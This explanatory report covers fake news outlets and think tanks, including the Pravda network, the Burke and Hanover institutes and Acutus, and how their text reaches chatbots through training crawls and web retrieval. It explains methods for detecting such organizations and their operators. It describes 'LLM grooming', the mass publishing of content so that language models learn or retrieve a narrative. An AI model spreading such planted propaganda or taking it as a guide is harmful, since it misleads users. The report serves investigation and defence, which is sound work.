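# Synthetic organizations in AI training data: how to detect them and measure their effect

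## What synthetic organizations are and how their text reaches a language model

A synthetic organization is a news outlet, institute, company or association that somebody presents as independent although its staff, authors or independence are fake. Its operator is the person, firm or state that runs it, and one operator may run hundreds. The practice is older than chatbots, but it affects them because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that automated crawlers gather from the web. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. An invented institute can therefore become a chatbot's source even if hardly anyone has visited its site.

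The San Francisco Telegraph, for example, sounds like a city newspaper but takes much of its news from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions*. CopyCop is a network of such outlets. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ties it to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. According to Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda*, CopyCop put up more than 200 new sites in 2025, including supposed local media in Canada and Norway and "fact-checking organizations" publishing in Turkish and Swahili. Not all invented organizations pose as newspapers. The security company Recorded Future (2024) found CopyCop amplifying the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Recorded Future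 classes as a Russian influence front.

### What does not count

An organization is synthetic because of a false claim about who stands behind it. Whether its articles are true is a separate matter.

A real state outlet such as RT is not synthetic, even if its output is misleading, because it publishes under its own name and anyone can look up who owns it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (2024) treats state-backed media and faux local news outlets as separate categories, even though both carry RT's material. The San Francisco Telegraph, for example, is a synthetic organization even when it carries the same article as RT's site.

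An advocacy group that has real directors and tells readers who funds it is also a real organization, even if it argues one side relentlessly. A group that claims independence while a funder secretly controls it is a different case.

Sites that publish machine-generated text to earn advertising money are harder to classify. A page of automated phone reviews with no byline and no claimed newsroom falls outside the definition, because machine authorship alone doesn't deceive readers about an organization. A site whose owner invents a staff of reporters meets the definition, even when the motive is advertising money.

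Some organizations disclose who runs them but make other doubtful claims about themselves. In April 2025 Russia's foreign ministry unveiled a Global Fact-Checking Network, which its spokeswoman called a "global civic initiative", according to DW. The ministry's role is public, but the description "civic" is doubtful. In cases like this, recording which element is false (staff, authorship or independence) is more useful than giving a single verdict.

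### Two routes to a chatbot's answer

Text from such a site can reach a chatbot's answer through training or through retrieval.

Training begins with a web crawl. A crawler follows links or a sitemap (a file listing a site's pages) and saves what the server sends back. Many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of the archive by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Developers then curate the crawled pages into a training corpus by separating the article text from menus and code, removing duplicates, and filtering out pages that look like junk or are on a blocklist.

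In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each fragment of text in the corpus from the fragments before it. Training reduces the sum of −log *p*(next fragment | preceding fragments) over the whole corpus through many small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. One article's influence is spread over weights that also encode everything else the model has learned, so an engineer can't open and edit the article as if it were a file. Post-training then uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn this base model into an assistant. This can change what the model says, so a text's influence on the base model may rarely show in the chatbot's answers.

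Retrieval bypasses these steps. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search, software fetches some of the results and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. A page can appear in an answer soon after a search engine indexes it, even if the model's training ended years earlier. Search ranking strongly influences which pages are fetched, particularly in a data void, a topic with so little credible coverage that poor sources fill the results.

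The two routes need different remedies. A company that learns of a bad source can block its domain from retrieval the same day. DFRLab argues that removing text already in the weights requires a full and very expensive retraining. Even if that claim is too strong, a company can't delete a learned article the way it would delete a page. Blocking doesn't catch everything either, because operators change domains and other sites quote them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles in forty-four languages linking to one network of pro-Russian sites, and blocking those sites would not block the Wikipedia articles.

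The routes also require different evidence, but public accounts have confused them. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated that network's false claims about a third of the time, and described the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) named training data in its headline but quoted NewsGuard about retrieval. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also said, in its summary of the NewsGuard study, that the content goes into training data. That may be true, but a chatbot's repetition of a claim does not show whether the claim came through training or retrieval.

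### The Pravda network

The network is called Pravda, after the Russian word for truth, and has no connection with the Russian newspapers of that name. VIGINUM, the French government service that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 in a technical report, *Portal Kombat*. VIGINUM's analysts started from one French-language site and identified a network of 193. None of the sites carried original reporting. Software copied posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official local websites, and machine-translated them for Western audiences. Five of the sites published 152,464 articles in under three months.

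DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, confirmed VIGINUM's finding that the sites lead back to TigerWeb, a web agency in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, but the sites kept publishing, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The sites fit the definition of synthetic organizations because they only appear to be independent of each other. The operator presents one system as dozens of separate national and local portals. They are not well disguised, though, as VIGINUM noted that the French site names its sources at the foot of each article.

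Published counts of the sites run from 87 to 193. Within weeks of the network's exposure, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) confirmed that the network was still growing. The operator later moved most of it onto subdomains of a single domain, so one site could have several addresses. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, therefore counts addresses and sites separately in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). NewsGuard's figure of 150 appears in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and a later count appears in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025).

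| Date | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | VIGINUM | 193 sites | 5 "pravda" sites for Western countries, 41 wartime sites for Ukrainian localities, 147 older Russian and Ukrainian portals, some of them offline |
| February 2025 | DFRLab | 140 subdomains | Portals for more than 83 countries and regions |
| February 2025 | American Sunlight Project | 97 sites at 182 addresses | The "pravda" group, with eight related sites |
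| March 2025 | Axios, reporting NewsGuard | 150 sites | Includes about 40 Russian-language sites named after regions of Ukraine |
| November 2025 | ISD | 87 sites | A central domain and its subdomains |
| April 2026 | DFRLab | More than 150 sites | Output in more than eighty languages |

The counts of "over 190" and "about 150" were thus made a year apart and cover different parts of the operation. Without the 40 or so Ukrainian-region sites, NewsGuard's 150 falls to about 110, close to the American Sunlight Project's 97. Most likely, NewsGuard left out the 147 older portals, and the "pravda" group had grown from five sites to around a hundred. The similarity between 147 and 150 is a coincidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model whose developers filtered the network out of their data, still gives the older figure of "over 190" and cites VIGINUM.

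The best-known estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is less certain than its popularity suggests. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted the articles each published over 48 hours in January and February 2025, and found a mean of 213.4 per site. It then extrapolated to the whole network over a year. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about two million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. In its announcement, the group gave a more cautious figure of "at least 3 million" a year.

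NewsGuard then gave 3.6 million as the number of articles published "in 2024", and others repeated it. But DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counted just over 3.7 million articles in the sites' own data feed by April 2025, including those from 2023 and the first months of 2025. Unless that dataset is missing many articles, the total for 2024 must have been well under 3.6 million. As a yearly rate for 2025, however, 3.6 million was if anything too low. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* gives a running total of 5,089,708 on 8 August 2025, which implies about 1.4 million new articles in sixteen weeks, or about 4.5 million a year.

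Few people read these sites. VIGINUM put the average for the five Western sites at about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, a small number for sites that post day and night. The American Sunlight Project found that the United States site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and that 67 Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers. The 955 figure is often cited, but that site was barely a month old, so the older sites are a fairer measure of readership.

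### "LLM grooming" and the question of purpose

This mismatch between output and readership led the American Sunlight Project to propose that the content was intended for machines. Its report of 26 February 2025 (primary author Sophia Freuden, according to EU DisinfoLab) coined the term "LLM grooming" for placing content to make language models more likely to reproduce a particular narrative. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) had already shown in June 2024 that chatbots cited Dougan's invented local newspapers as authorities.

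People have since used "LLM grooming" in different senses. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense, contaminating training corpora before a model's release, from a broader one that also includes exploiting retrieval afterwards. Lawfare reserves the term for deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems, and excludes planted stories that reach search results and end up in answers by accident. The broad sense, publishing in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve the text, fits the Pravda debate best because so much of the evidence concerns retrieval.

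Nobody has established the network's intent. The American Sunlight Project suggested three motives that may operate together: grooming language models, saturating the web so that people and secondary sources come across the content, and exploiting the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to believe claims they have seen repeatedly. To support the grooming motive, it pointed to the sites' lack of a search function, their unreliable scrolling, their search engine optimization, and the network's start date, which it puts at February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared.

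These points are only suggestive. DFRLab traced the network's earliest articles to March 2014 and found that the old and new sites run on the same internal software, so the method of mass automated copying predates ChatGPT by years. A cheap template would produce clumsy pages whoever the audience is. Search optimization attracts human searchers as well as crawlers, and VIGINUM, which documented it, explained it as a way to reach a wide audience. DFRLab has repeatedly said that the network also serves to carry the output of sanctioned Russian media past European bans, which explains the copying and translation without any reference to AI.

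VIGINUM, DFRLab and the American Sunlight Project cite no document in which TigerWeb states its aim. The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from Dougan, who told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez present this as foreshadowing what Pravda did, but Dougan's known network is CopyCop. His remark is indirect evidence about TigerWeb, because it shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists.

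Reports on the Pravda network differ much more in how they word its intent than in their evidence. The American Sunlight Project wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* says the operation "aims (and succeeds)" at polluting them. DFRLab's 2026 audit calls the intention almost certain and adds that the sites' sitemap helps crawlers find their pages, though ordinary sitemaps do this too. Grooming language models is a plausible motive, probably one of several. Researchers can measure contamination without knowing the motive, because crawlers collect pages the same way whatever the publisher intended.

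### The questions in order

To get from a suspicious website to a claim about a language model, an investigator has to answer these questions:

1. Is the organization what it claims to be?
2. Who operates it, and what other sites does the same operator run?
3. Which other sources endorse it, by linking to it, citing it, republishing it or recommending it?
4. Has a web crawl collected its pages, with the article text in them?
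5. How many of those pages survive curation and enter a training corpus?
6. Is that enough text to change what a model says?
7. Does a particular released model show signs of having learned it?
8. Do chatbots retrieve and cite the pages when people ask questions?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Common Crawl indexed many sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names, but the articles on those sites load only when a browser runs a script, which the crawler does not do. DFRLab's spot checks found pages with no article text. The crawler did save nearly 10,000 pages from RRN, an outlet of the Russian operation Doppelganger, but DFRLab still could not get a large Meta model to reproduce any of its articles. The text may never have entered the training corpus, or it may have entered but had too little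 effect on the model to detect. The last question is separate from the other four because a chatbot can retrieve a page that was never in any training corpus.

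## Checking whether an organization is what it claims to be

Two doubtful institutes that drew press attention in August 2026 were built very differently. The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" based in Israel and listed famous scholars, including Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places it at the core of an influence operation whose ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Russia. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy listed nobody. It published reports on Israel, Gaza and antisemitism, and a notice at the foot of each page named the New York company that distributed them for the Israeli government. Neither a search for copied text nor a detector of AI writing would catch both institutes, since the first would expose only Burke and the second would flag only Hanover.

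Before contacting anyone, an investigator should save dated copies of the site, because operators edit their pages once people start asking questions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noticed in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that Burke changed the author's name on one copied article after OpenAI published its findings. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026) reports that Hanover added a page about its funding after the first press reports.

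### Legal entity and address

The investigator looks for the organization's name in the public company and charity registers of the place where it claims to be based, then for an office at the address it gives. The Guardian found no sign of a legal entity for Hanover in any jurisdiction, and no physical address. The site's terms of use invoke the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" without naming the state.

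A missing registration means that nobody is legally responsible for the work under that name, but real people may still be behind it. A genuine group can operate as a project of a registered parent, under a trade name, or informally in its first months, and the United States has no single national company register to search. This partly fits Hanover. Piro, the company that distributes Hanover's reports, gives an address on Fifth Avenue, and Piro's two co-founders each own half of the company, according to The Jerusalem Post. When a site names a company behind it, the investigator should repeat the check on that company.

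Passing the check proves little, because a registration shows only that somebody filed the papers. The registration can also be out of date. Machado and Alaphilippe, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, found the Indian news agency ANI repeatedly quoting a think tank that had dissolved in 2014. OpenAI noted that Burke's site gave a street address in Israel, but did not report whether Israel's registers list the institute.

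The web address's registration date is a weaker clue. Burke's address was registered in February 2025, but every new institute has a recently registered one. The date matters when it contradicts the organization's claimed history.

### Named staff

The investigator checks whether each person on the staff page has records older than the organization, such as publications or a university profile. A reverse image search can find where else their portrait appears. The investigator then asks to speak to each person.

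Reporters at Drop Site News investigated the Beltway Grid Policy Centre, a supposed Washington think tank whose reports attacked Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister. Its site listed twelve staff but no director, according to Deccan Herald's *Pakistan Army created a fake think-tank based out of Washington DC*. The reporters could reach none of the twelve and found no office, and the team picture was a stock photo. An entire staff that reporters can't reach is much harder to explain than one untraceable employee or a stock photo, since junior researchers leave few traces and small organizations do use stock photos.

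It is less clear who created Beltway Grid. ThePrint's *Did Pakistan Army create fake DC think tank to spread propaganda?* reports that the centre's estimate of the cost of protests, 190 billion rupees a day, matched a figure in a document allegedly circulated inside the Pakistani army. Two of the centre's supposed experts also specialized in "5th Generation Warfare", a phrase the Pakistani military favours. A sympathizer with access to the same figures could have produced both matches, so they don't establish that the army created the centre.

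A reporter who exists only as software is a newer problem. In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" of the news site The Wire by Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, to request an interview, and offered only written questions. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, could find nobody of that name connected with the site. The name is common, so the failed search proves little, but Johnston also read the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. The site's public data feed recorded how each story passed through an automated review. The median time from the first resolved issue to the last was 44 seconds, and 42 of the 94 published stories still had the status "needs_revision". The code and the feed are better evidence than the name search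 because they come from the operator's own production system.

Hanover avoids using false names by not naming its researchers. On its about page, which 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes at length, the institute calls unsigned work "the convention at institutional publishers" and argues that accountability rests with the registered distributor, whose name is on every page. It says it leaves its researchers unnamed because "a finding should stand or fall on its sources" and because the subject attracts harassment.

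Organizations can have good reasons to publish without bylines. *The Economist* prints most of its articles unsigned, and people who write about Israel and Gaza do face harassment, so a missing byline doesn't prove fabrication. But anonymity prevents readers from checking the researchers' training, their conflicts of interest, or whether they exist. For example, the Hanover Institute says in *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) that a language model coded the video transcripts and a person then read the results, but nobody outside the institute can confirm that a person read them.

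Hanover says readers should judge the sources, which is also worth doing. The Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) opens with a test of six language models in which attempts to draw out biased content succeeded between 0% and 76% of the time, depending on the model, "averaging 75.7%". These figures can't all describe the same results, because if one model scored 0% and none scored above 76%, the average can't exceed about 63%. A chart further down shows that the range covers only antisemitic content, for which the six rates average 51%, while the 75.7% covers eight kinds of bias. Genuine think tanks make such mistakes too, so this one doesn't help determine whether Hanover is fake, but it weakens the argument that good sourcing makes named authors unnecessary.

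### Whether the listed experts know

An organization can pass the staff check by listing real experts who have never heard of it. Only those experts can expose this, so the investigator has to write to them, using an address from their university or employer, never one from the suspect site.

Burke fails this check badly. Its roster included at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt, a senior fellow at the council, reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of Burke. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she was not associated with the institute. Other listed experts, including the Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri, had died before Burke was founded. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF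 denied.

An organization may innocently list one expert without that person's knowledge. A site that republishes articles may create an author page for each writer, and a careless editor may label those writers "experts". Aaronson's case looks a little like this, because the site carried an article she had written. A dead scholar could likewise appear on an honorary list. But carelessness does not explain listing UNICEF as a partner, and none of the three accounts cites a listed scholar who confirms having joined. Chomsky and Fukuyama had not answered Quiroz-Gutierrez when he published, but they may have been busy, so their silence is not evidence either way.

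OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented Burke at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They may have taken part knowingly, or they may have believed they were joining an ordinary institute. Anyone who names them publicly should first establish which is true.

### Where the articles come from

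An investigator can check whether an article is original by searching for several of its distinctive sentences in quotation marks, then comparing its author and date with those of any earlier copy. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the Burke site linked to its experts, dated between September 2025 and May 2026. Thirty-four were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

Burke credited some of the copied articles to the wrong people. One, on the economic corridor between China and Pakistan, came from a text by Yunas Samad of Bradford University that Cambridge University Press published in July 2025. Burke credited it to a different professor, at Nottingham. Another, on migration, came from a Migration Policy Institute text by Kate Hooper and two co-authors. Burke credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used a photograph that also appears on a 2017 speaker page about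 her. The similar names suggest that someone, or some software, searched for "Kate" and picked the wrong person.

Copying alone can be innocent, because many sites republish articles under licence. A legitimate republisher credits the real author and usually the original publication, so Burke's false credits rule out legitimate republishing for the articles concerned, though not necessarily for all 34. OpenAI wrote that the articles were copied, "sometimes with false attribution". Quiroz-Gutierrez restated this as 34 misattributed articles, a stronger claim.

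OpenAI does not say how it chose the 36 articles. If it chose them at random, the share of copies among all the expert-linked articles is probably between 82% and 98% (a 95% confidence interval). The sample also excludes the site's country reports, which were the political core of the project and which OpenAI does not describe as copied.

A detector of AI writing would have been nearly useless on this sample. The text of 34 of the 36 articles was copied from existing publications, much of it written by real scholars. If all 34 copies were human work, a perfect detector could have flagged at most two articles. OpenAI's investigators found the operation because they could see ChatGPT accounts being used to write posts promoting the site.

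The Guardian counted 124 Hanover reports between 6 and 14 August 2026, totaling more than 560,000 words. One 2022 study of comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages appears 454 times across 88 of them, including in reports on land registration and the blockade of Gaza. The reports look newly written but assembled from a template.

The pace of publication does not prove that a machine wrote the reports, and an investigator would need evidence from the text itself to show that. At an assumed 2,000 finished words a day, the reports would take one writer 280 days, or 31 writers nine days. But some of the copies that Piro filed with the Justice Department are dated late June and marked "updated August 6". If those dates are real and work began on 25 June, six writers could have finished everything by mid-August and published it in a burst. The dates could also be false, and an archived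 copy of the site from June or July would show whether they are.

### What AI-text detectors measure

A detector estimates how closely a passage resembles the output of language models. One method uses a language model to measure how predictable the passage is. For a text of *N* fragments, the usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(fragment | preceding fragments) )

A low value means that the model would have predicted most of the words, which is typical of machine text but also of boilerplate and other formulaic human prose. Another method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on many examples of human and machine writing. Both methods produce a score, and the detector's maker picks the threshold above which it reports "AI-written". A detector cannot determine whether the text is true, who paid for it or whether its named author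 exists.

Two error rates describe a detector's performance. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine texts it misses. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other, so a maker who advertises only one rate hasn't given enough information to judge the detector.

The investigations of Hanover and Acutus used two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. 404 Media ran three Hanover articles through Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* ran twelve Hanover articles through GPTZero, which flagged eleven as AI-written with "high confidence" and one with "moderate confidence". Johnston ran all 94 Acutus articles through Pangram, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28%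 as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

The two articles give little information about how often these AI-text detectors make mistakes. Johnston writes that Pangram "credibly claims a near-zero false-positive rate", and Responsible Statecraft writes that GPTZero "claims a low false-positive rate". Both phrases repeat the makers' claims, and neither article gives a specific false-positive rate, an outside test or any false-negative rate.

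An investigator can measure the detector's false-positive rate by running it on articles that comparable think tanks published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Those articles are almost certainly human work, so any that the detector flags are false alarms. If it flags none of 300, the true rate for that kind of writing is probably below about 1% (by the "rule of three", the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of texts).

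Even without such a test, it is fairly safe to conclude that machines wrote most of the Hanover articles sampled. Two detectors from different companies flagged every article they received, and isolated errors would rarely produce fifteen flags out of fifteen. However, the articles share a house style, so a mistake on one could recur on others, and the two samples cover at most 15 of the 124 reports. Machine authorship alone also does not make Hanover synthetic. Hanover openly uses a language model for its analysis, though the method section of its video study does not mention using one for drafting.

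### Screening thousands of sites

False alarms become a much bigger problem when an investigator has no particular suspect and runs a detector over a long list of sites. To illustrate, suppose the list contains 50 synthetic organizations that publish AI-written text and 9,950 honest sites with human authors. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of machine texts and 1% of human texts.

With one article tested per site, the detector flags 45 of the 50 synthetic organizations (0.90 × 50) and about 100 of the 9,950 honest sites (0.01 × 9,950). Only 45 of the 145 flagged sites, or 31%, are synthetic, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of human texts.

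Testing more articles per site increases false positives if one flagged article is enough to flag the whole site. The chance that at least one of 20 human articles triggers a false positive is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the detector would flag about 1,812 honest sites. Requiring at least ten flags out of 20 would remove nearly all of these if the errors were independent, but they may not be. If the 1% error rate comes from a small group of sites with unusually formulaic prose, those sites will be flagged repeatedly.

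Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not solve the problem, because honest organizations use AI too. If one in ten of 9,950 honest sites publishes AI-written text, the detector will flag 995 honest sites.

| Assumed conditions | Honest sites flagged | Synthetic organizations flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article per site, 1% false positives | about 100 | 45 | 31% |
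| One article per site, 0.1% false positives | about 10 | 45 | 82% |
| Any flag among 20 articles, 1% false positives | about 1,812 | 50 | 3% |
| Perfect detector, one honest site in ten uses AI | 995 | 50 | 5% |

The table still overstates how well the method works, because it assumes every synthetic organization writes with AI. If half of them copy human work, as Burke did, the share of alarms that are correct in the first row falls from 31% to about 19%, and the detector misses nearly all of those that copy.

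Detectors are more useful late in an investigation. With the same assumed rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by 0.90/0.01 = 90. If the investigator already thinks there is a 50% chance that the text is machine-written, one flag raises that probability to about 99%.

### Funding disclosures

Many organizations publish nothing about their funders, perhaps because a donor wants privacy or because they have no budget worth reporting. A statement about funding that documents contradict is stronger evidence of deception than silence. In the United States, one source of such documents is the public register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires people who work for foreign governments to influence the American public to disclose the arrangement.

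Piro submitted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 June, naming its client as Havas Media Germany, an advertising company acting for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The accompanying contract, dated 30 April, describes a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for producing videos, and does not mention a research institute. A second order, dated 20 July and worth $100,000, fits Hanover better because, according to The Jerusalem Post, it covered research and editorial work for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry.

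The documents are work orders, which set out what a client agreed to buy, but some press accounts describe the amounts as money already paid. Responsible Statecraft wrote that Piro "has received" $900,000 for its work, and 404 Media wrote that Havas "paid" the additional $100,000. Piro answered "no" in the June filing when asked whether it had received any money for the client in the preceding sixty days. The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings do not prove that Havas paid the full sums or that either order was solely for Hanover.

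Hanover's link to the Israeli government is nevertheless firm, because Piro filed Hanover's reports under the same registration and each filed copy carries the notice naming Piro, Havas and LaPam. According to the Jerusalem Post, Hanover also calls itself government-funded and declines to describe itself as "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Unlike a typical front group, it does not hide its government funding, although several headlines call it "fake".

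Hanover's claim that it files every report it publishes still needs checking. 404 Media wrote that Piro had uploaded each article, but the numbering of Piro's informational materials in the U.S. Department of Justice index had reached only 60 by 4 September, while the Guardian counted 124 reports. Some files may contain several reports, so the gap is not yet evidence that the claim is false. An investigator could check by opening all the files and matching their titles to the published reports.

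The register is far from complete. The law firm Saul Ewing (2026) says that in 2025 the Justice Department played down FARA enforcement and limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. An operator who doesn't register therefore runs less risk than before. Even when contractors do register, the links between them can be hard to trace. The Guardian found five American firms that named Havas as intermediary in separate registrations, including Piro and Clock Tower X, which runs other pro-Israel sites. As the foreign client, Havas did not have to file anything linking the five firms.

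Domestic clients do not appear in the register, so Johnston had to look elsewhere for the operator of Acutus. He found that Patrick Hynes, president of the public-relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site. Acutus quoted Hynes in one article, and its coverage often favoured Novus's clients. The chief executive of one of those clients, the consulting firm Targeted Victory, co-founded Leading the Future, a political committee funded mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z.

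The evidence weakens with each step along that chain. The connection to Novus is circumstantial but specific, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) treats it as the most direct connection. The connection to the committee is based on a name in a client list and similar political arguments, and only about 15% of the articles concerned AI. Futurism calls the evidence "not a smoking gun". According to Obsolete, OpenAI has denied funding the committee or having any corporate affiliation with it, though that denial does not cover what the company's president does with his own money. Johnston writes only that the committee "appears" to be funding the site.

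### Language traces

Odd phrases can show that a text is a translation, and sometimes which language it came from. A Burke article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that the author had probably written in a Slavic language and used machine translation.

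The inference about language is sound, but it doesn't show where the author is. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, so an honest institute there could easily employ a Russian-speaking analyst who uses a poor translation program. The evidence for Russia comes from OpenAI's account data. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, used software that hid their location, and told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. Outsiders cannot inspect those accounts, so they have to rely on OpenAI's judgment.

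The absence of odd phrases is now almost no evidence that an organization is genuine, because a language model can turn a Russian draft into fluent English. Burke's operators used a model for their social media posts, but clumsy wording remained in articles that OpenAI's models had not written. Future operators can use a model for the articles too.

### A graded verdict

A yes-or-no answer would force Burke and Hanover into the same category or declare one of them innocent. Four grades describe such cases better:

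- *Fabricated*: the organization lists staff, authors, experts or partners who do not exist or never agreed to take part, on a scale that carelessness cannot explain.
- *Covertly directed*: the people and their work are real, but somebody whom the organization hides or denies controls it.
- *Disclosed but opaque*: the organization says who is behind it, but outsiders cannot identify its authors or check how they work.
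- *Genuine*: real people answer for the work, and the organization's claims about its independence survive checking.

The first two grades meet the definition of a synthetic organization. *Disclosed but opaque* meets it only if one of the disclosures proves false. The operator's identity belongs in a separate entry, because the evidence for it is often weaker than the evidence of fabrication.

| Organization | Grade | Main evidence | Operator |
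|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Fabricated | Experts who had never heard of it, false credits on copied articles, UNICEF's denial | People in Russia, very likely, according to OpenAI; the role of individuals in Israel is unknown |
| The Wire by Acutus | Fabricated | An invented reporter, the site's own code and production records | Novus Public Affairs, probably; the political committee is unproven |
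| Beltway Grid Policy Centre | Fabricated | Twelve staff whom reporters could not reach, no office | Unproven; Drop Site News suspects the Pakistani military |
| Hanover Institute | Disclosed but opaque | Foreign-agent filings and page notices, but no named authors or legal entity | Piro, for the Israeli government |

Burke disputes its grade. In a statement responding to coverage in *Le Monde*, it argued that third parties' use of its name or findings is not evidence of coordination or funding. This is generally true, since anyone can promote an institute without running it. But OpenAI traced some of the ChatGPT-written posts to accounts with Burke's name and logo, which makes the third-party explanation less likely. As Brandt points out, the statement also did not address UNICEF's denial. Burke's grade would stand even if it were right about Russia, because the roster and credits are false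 no matter who runs the site.

Hanover's grade is less certain because it depends on when the institute denied having outside funding. On its funding page, the institute now acknowledges that an earlier version "said the Institute operated without external funding", and adds that this was true at the time. That could be true if the institute began as an unpaid project before the July work order. If a dated copy shows that the denial was still on the page when Israeli money was already funding the work, the grade for that period would change to *covertly directed*.

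## Grouping sites by operator and counting them

After finding one synthetic organization, an investigator's next step is to find out what else its operator runs. If one person runs ten sites that make the same claim, those sites count as a single source for it. Estimates of the problem's size also depend on this grouping, because a single operator may run thousands of sites.

### Evidence of a shared operator

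Every website has records outside its own pages. Public registration records, known as WHOIS, show when a site's web address was registered. They used to name many owners too, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, notes that less of this information is now public. Most sites also have a digital certificate, a file that lets browsers encrypt the connection. The companies that issue certificates list them in public logs, and one certificate can cover several web addresses.

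A site also runs on a server, which has a numerical IP address. Two sites on one server may have the same owner, or separate owners may have bought cheap space from a hosting company that puts many customers on each server. Services such as Cloudflare, which protect sites from attack, make it harder to tell because they hide the real server and show the same few addresses for many unrelated sites. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the connection is even weaker when two sites only have IP addresses in the same range.

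Advertising and analytics codes are usually better evidence. A site that carries Google advertisements has a number beginning "pub-" in its code, which identifies the account Google pays. Codes beginning "UA-" or "G-" serve a similar purpose for Google's visitor statistics, and a GIJN guide shows how to find all of them in a page's source code. An operator with many sites has a practical reason to use one advertising account for all of them, and an unrelated site owner has no reason to send that operator money.

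Sites that share a code do not always share an operator. An agency may sell advertising for many independent sites through its own account, someone who steals a page may copy its codes too, and a site may still carry a previous owner's code. Indicator also reports that Google has changed how it handles analytics codes, which complicates the usual search.

Reused designs and text range from nearly worthless to very strong as evidence that sites share an operator. Several sites of Truefact, a supposed fact-checking organization, carried the masthead "The World Times" because their operator had never changed the sample text of a commercial template. Anyone who bought that template could have made the same mistake. Text that the operator wrote for private use is much better evidence, because outsiders don't have it. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes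 a group that left its instructions to an AI model in its sites' code. If the same unusual instructions appear on two sites, a shared operator is the most likely explanation.

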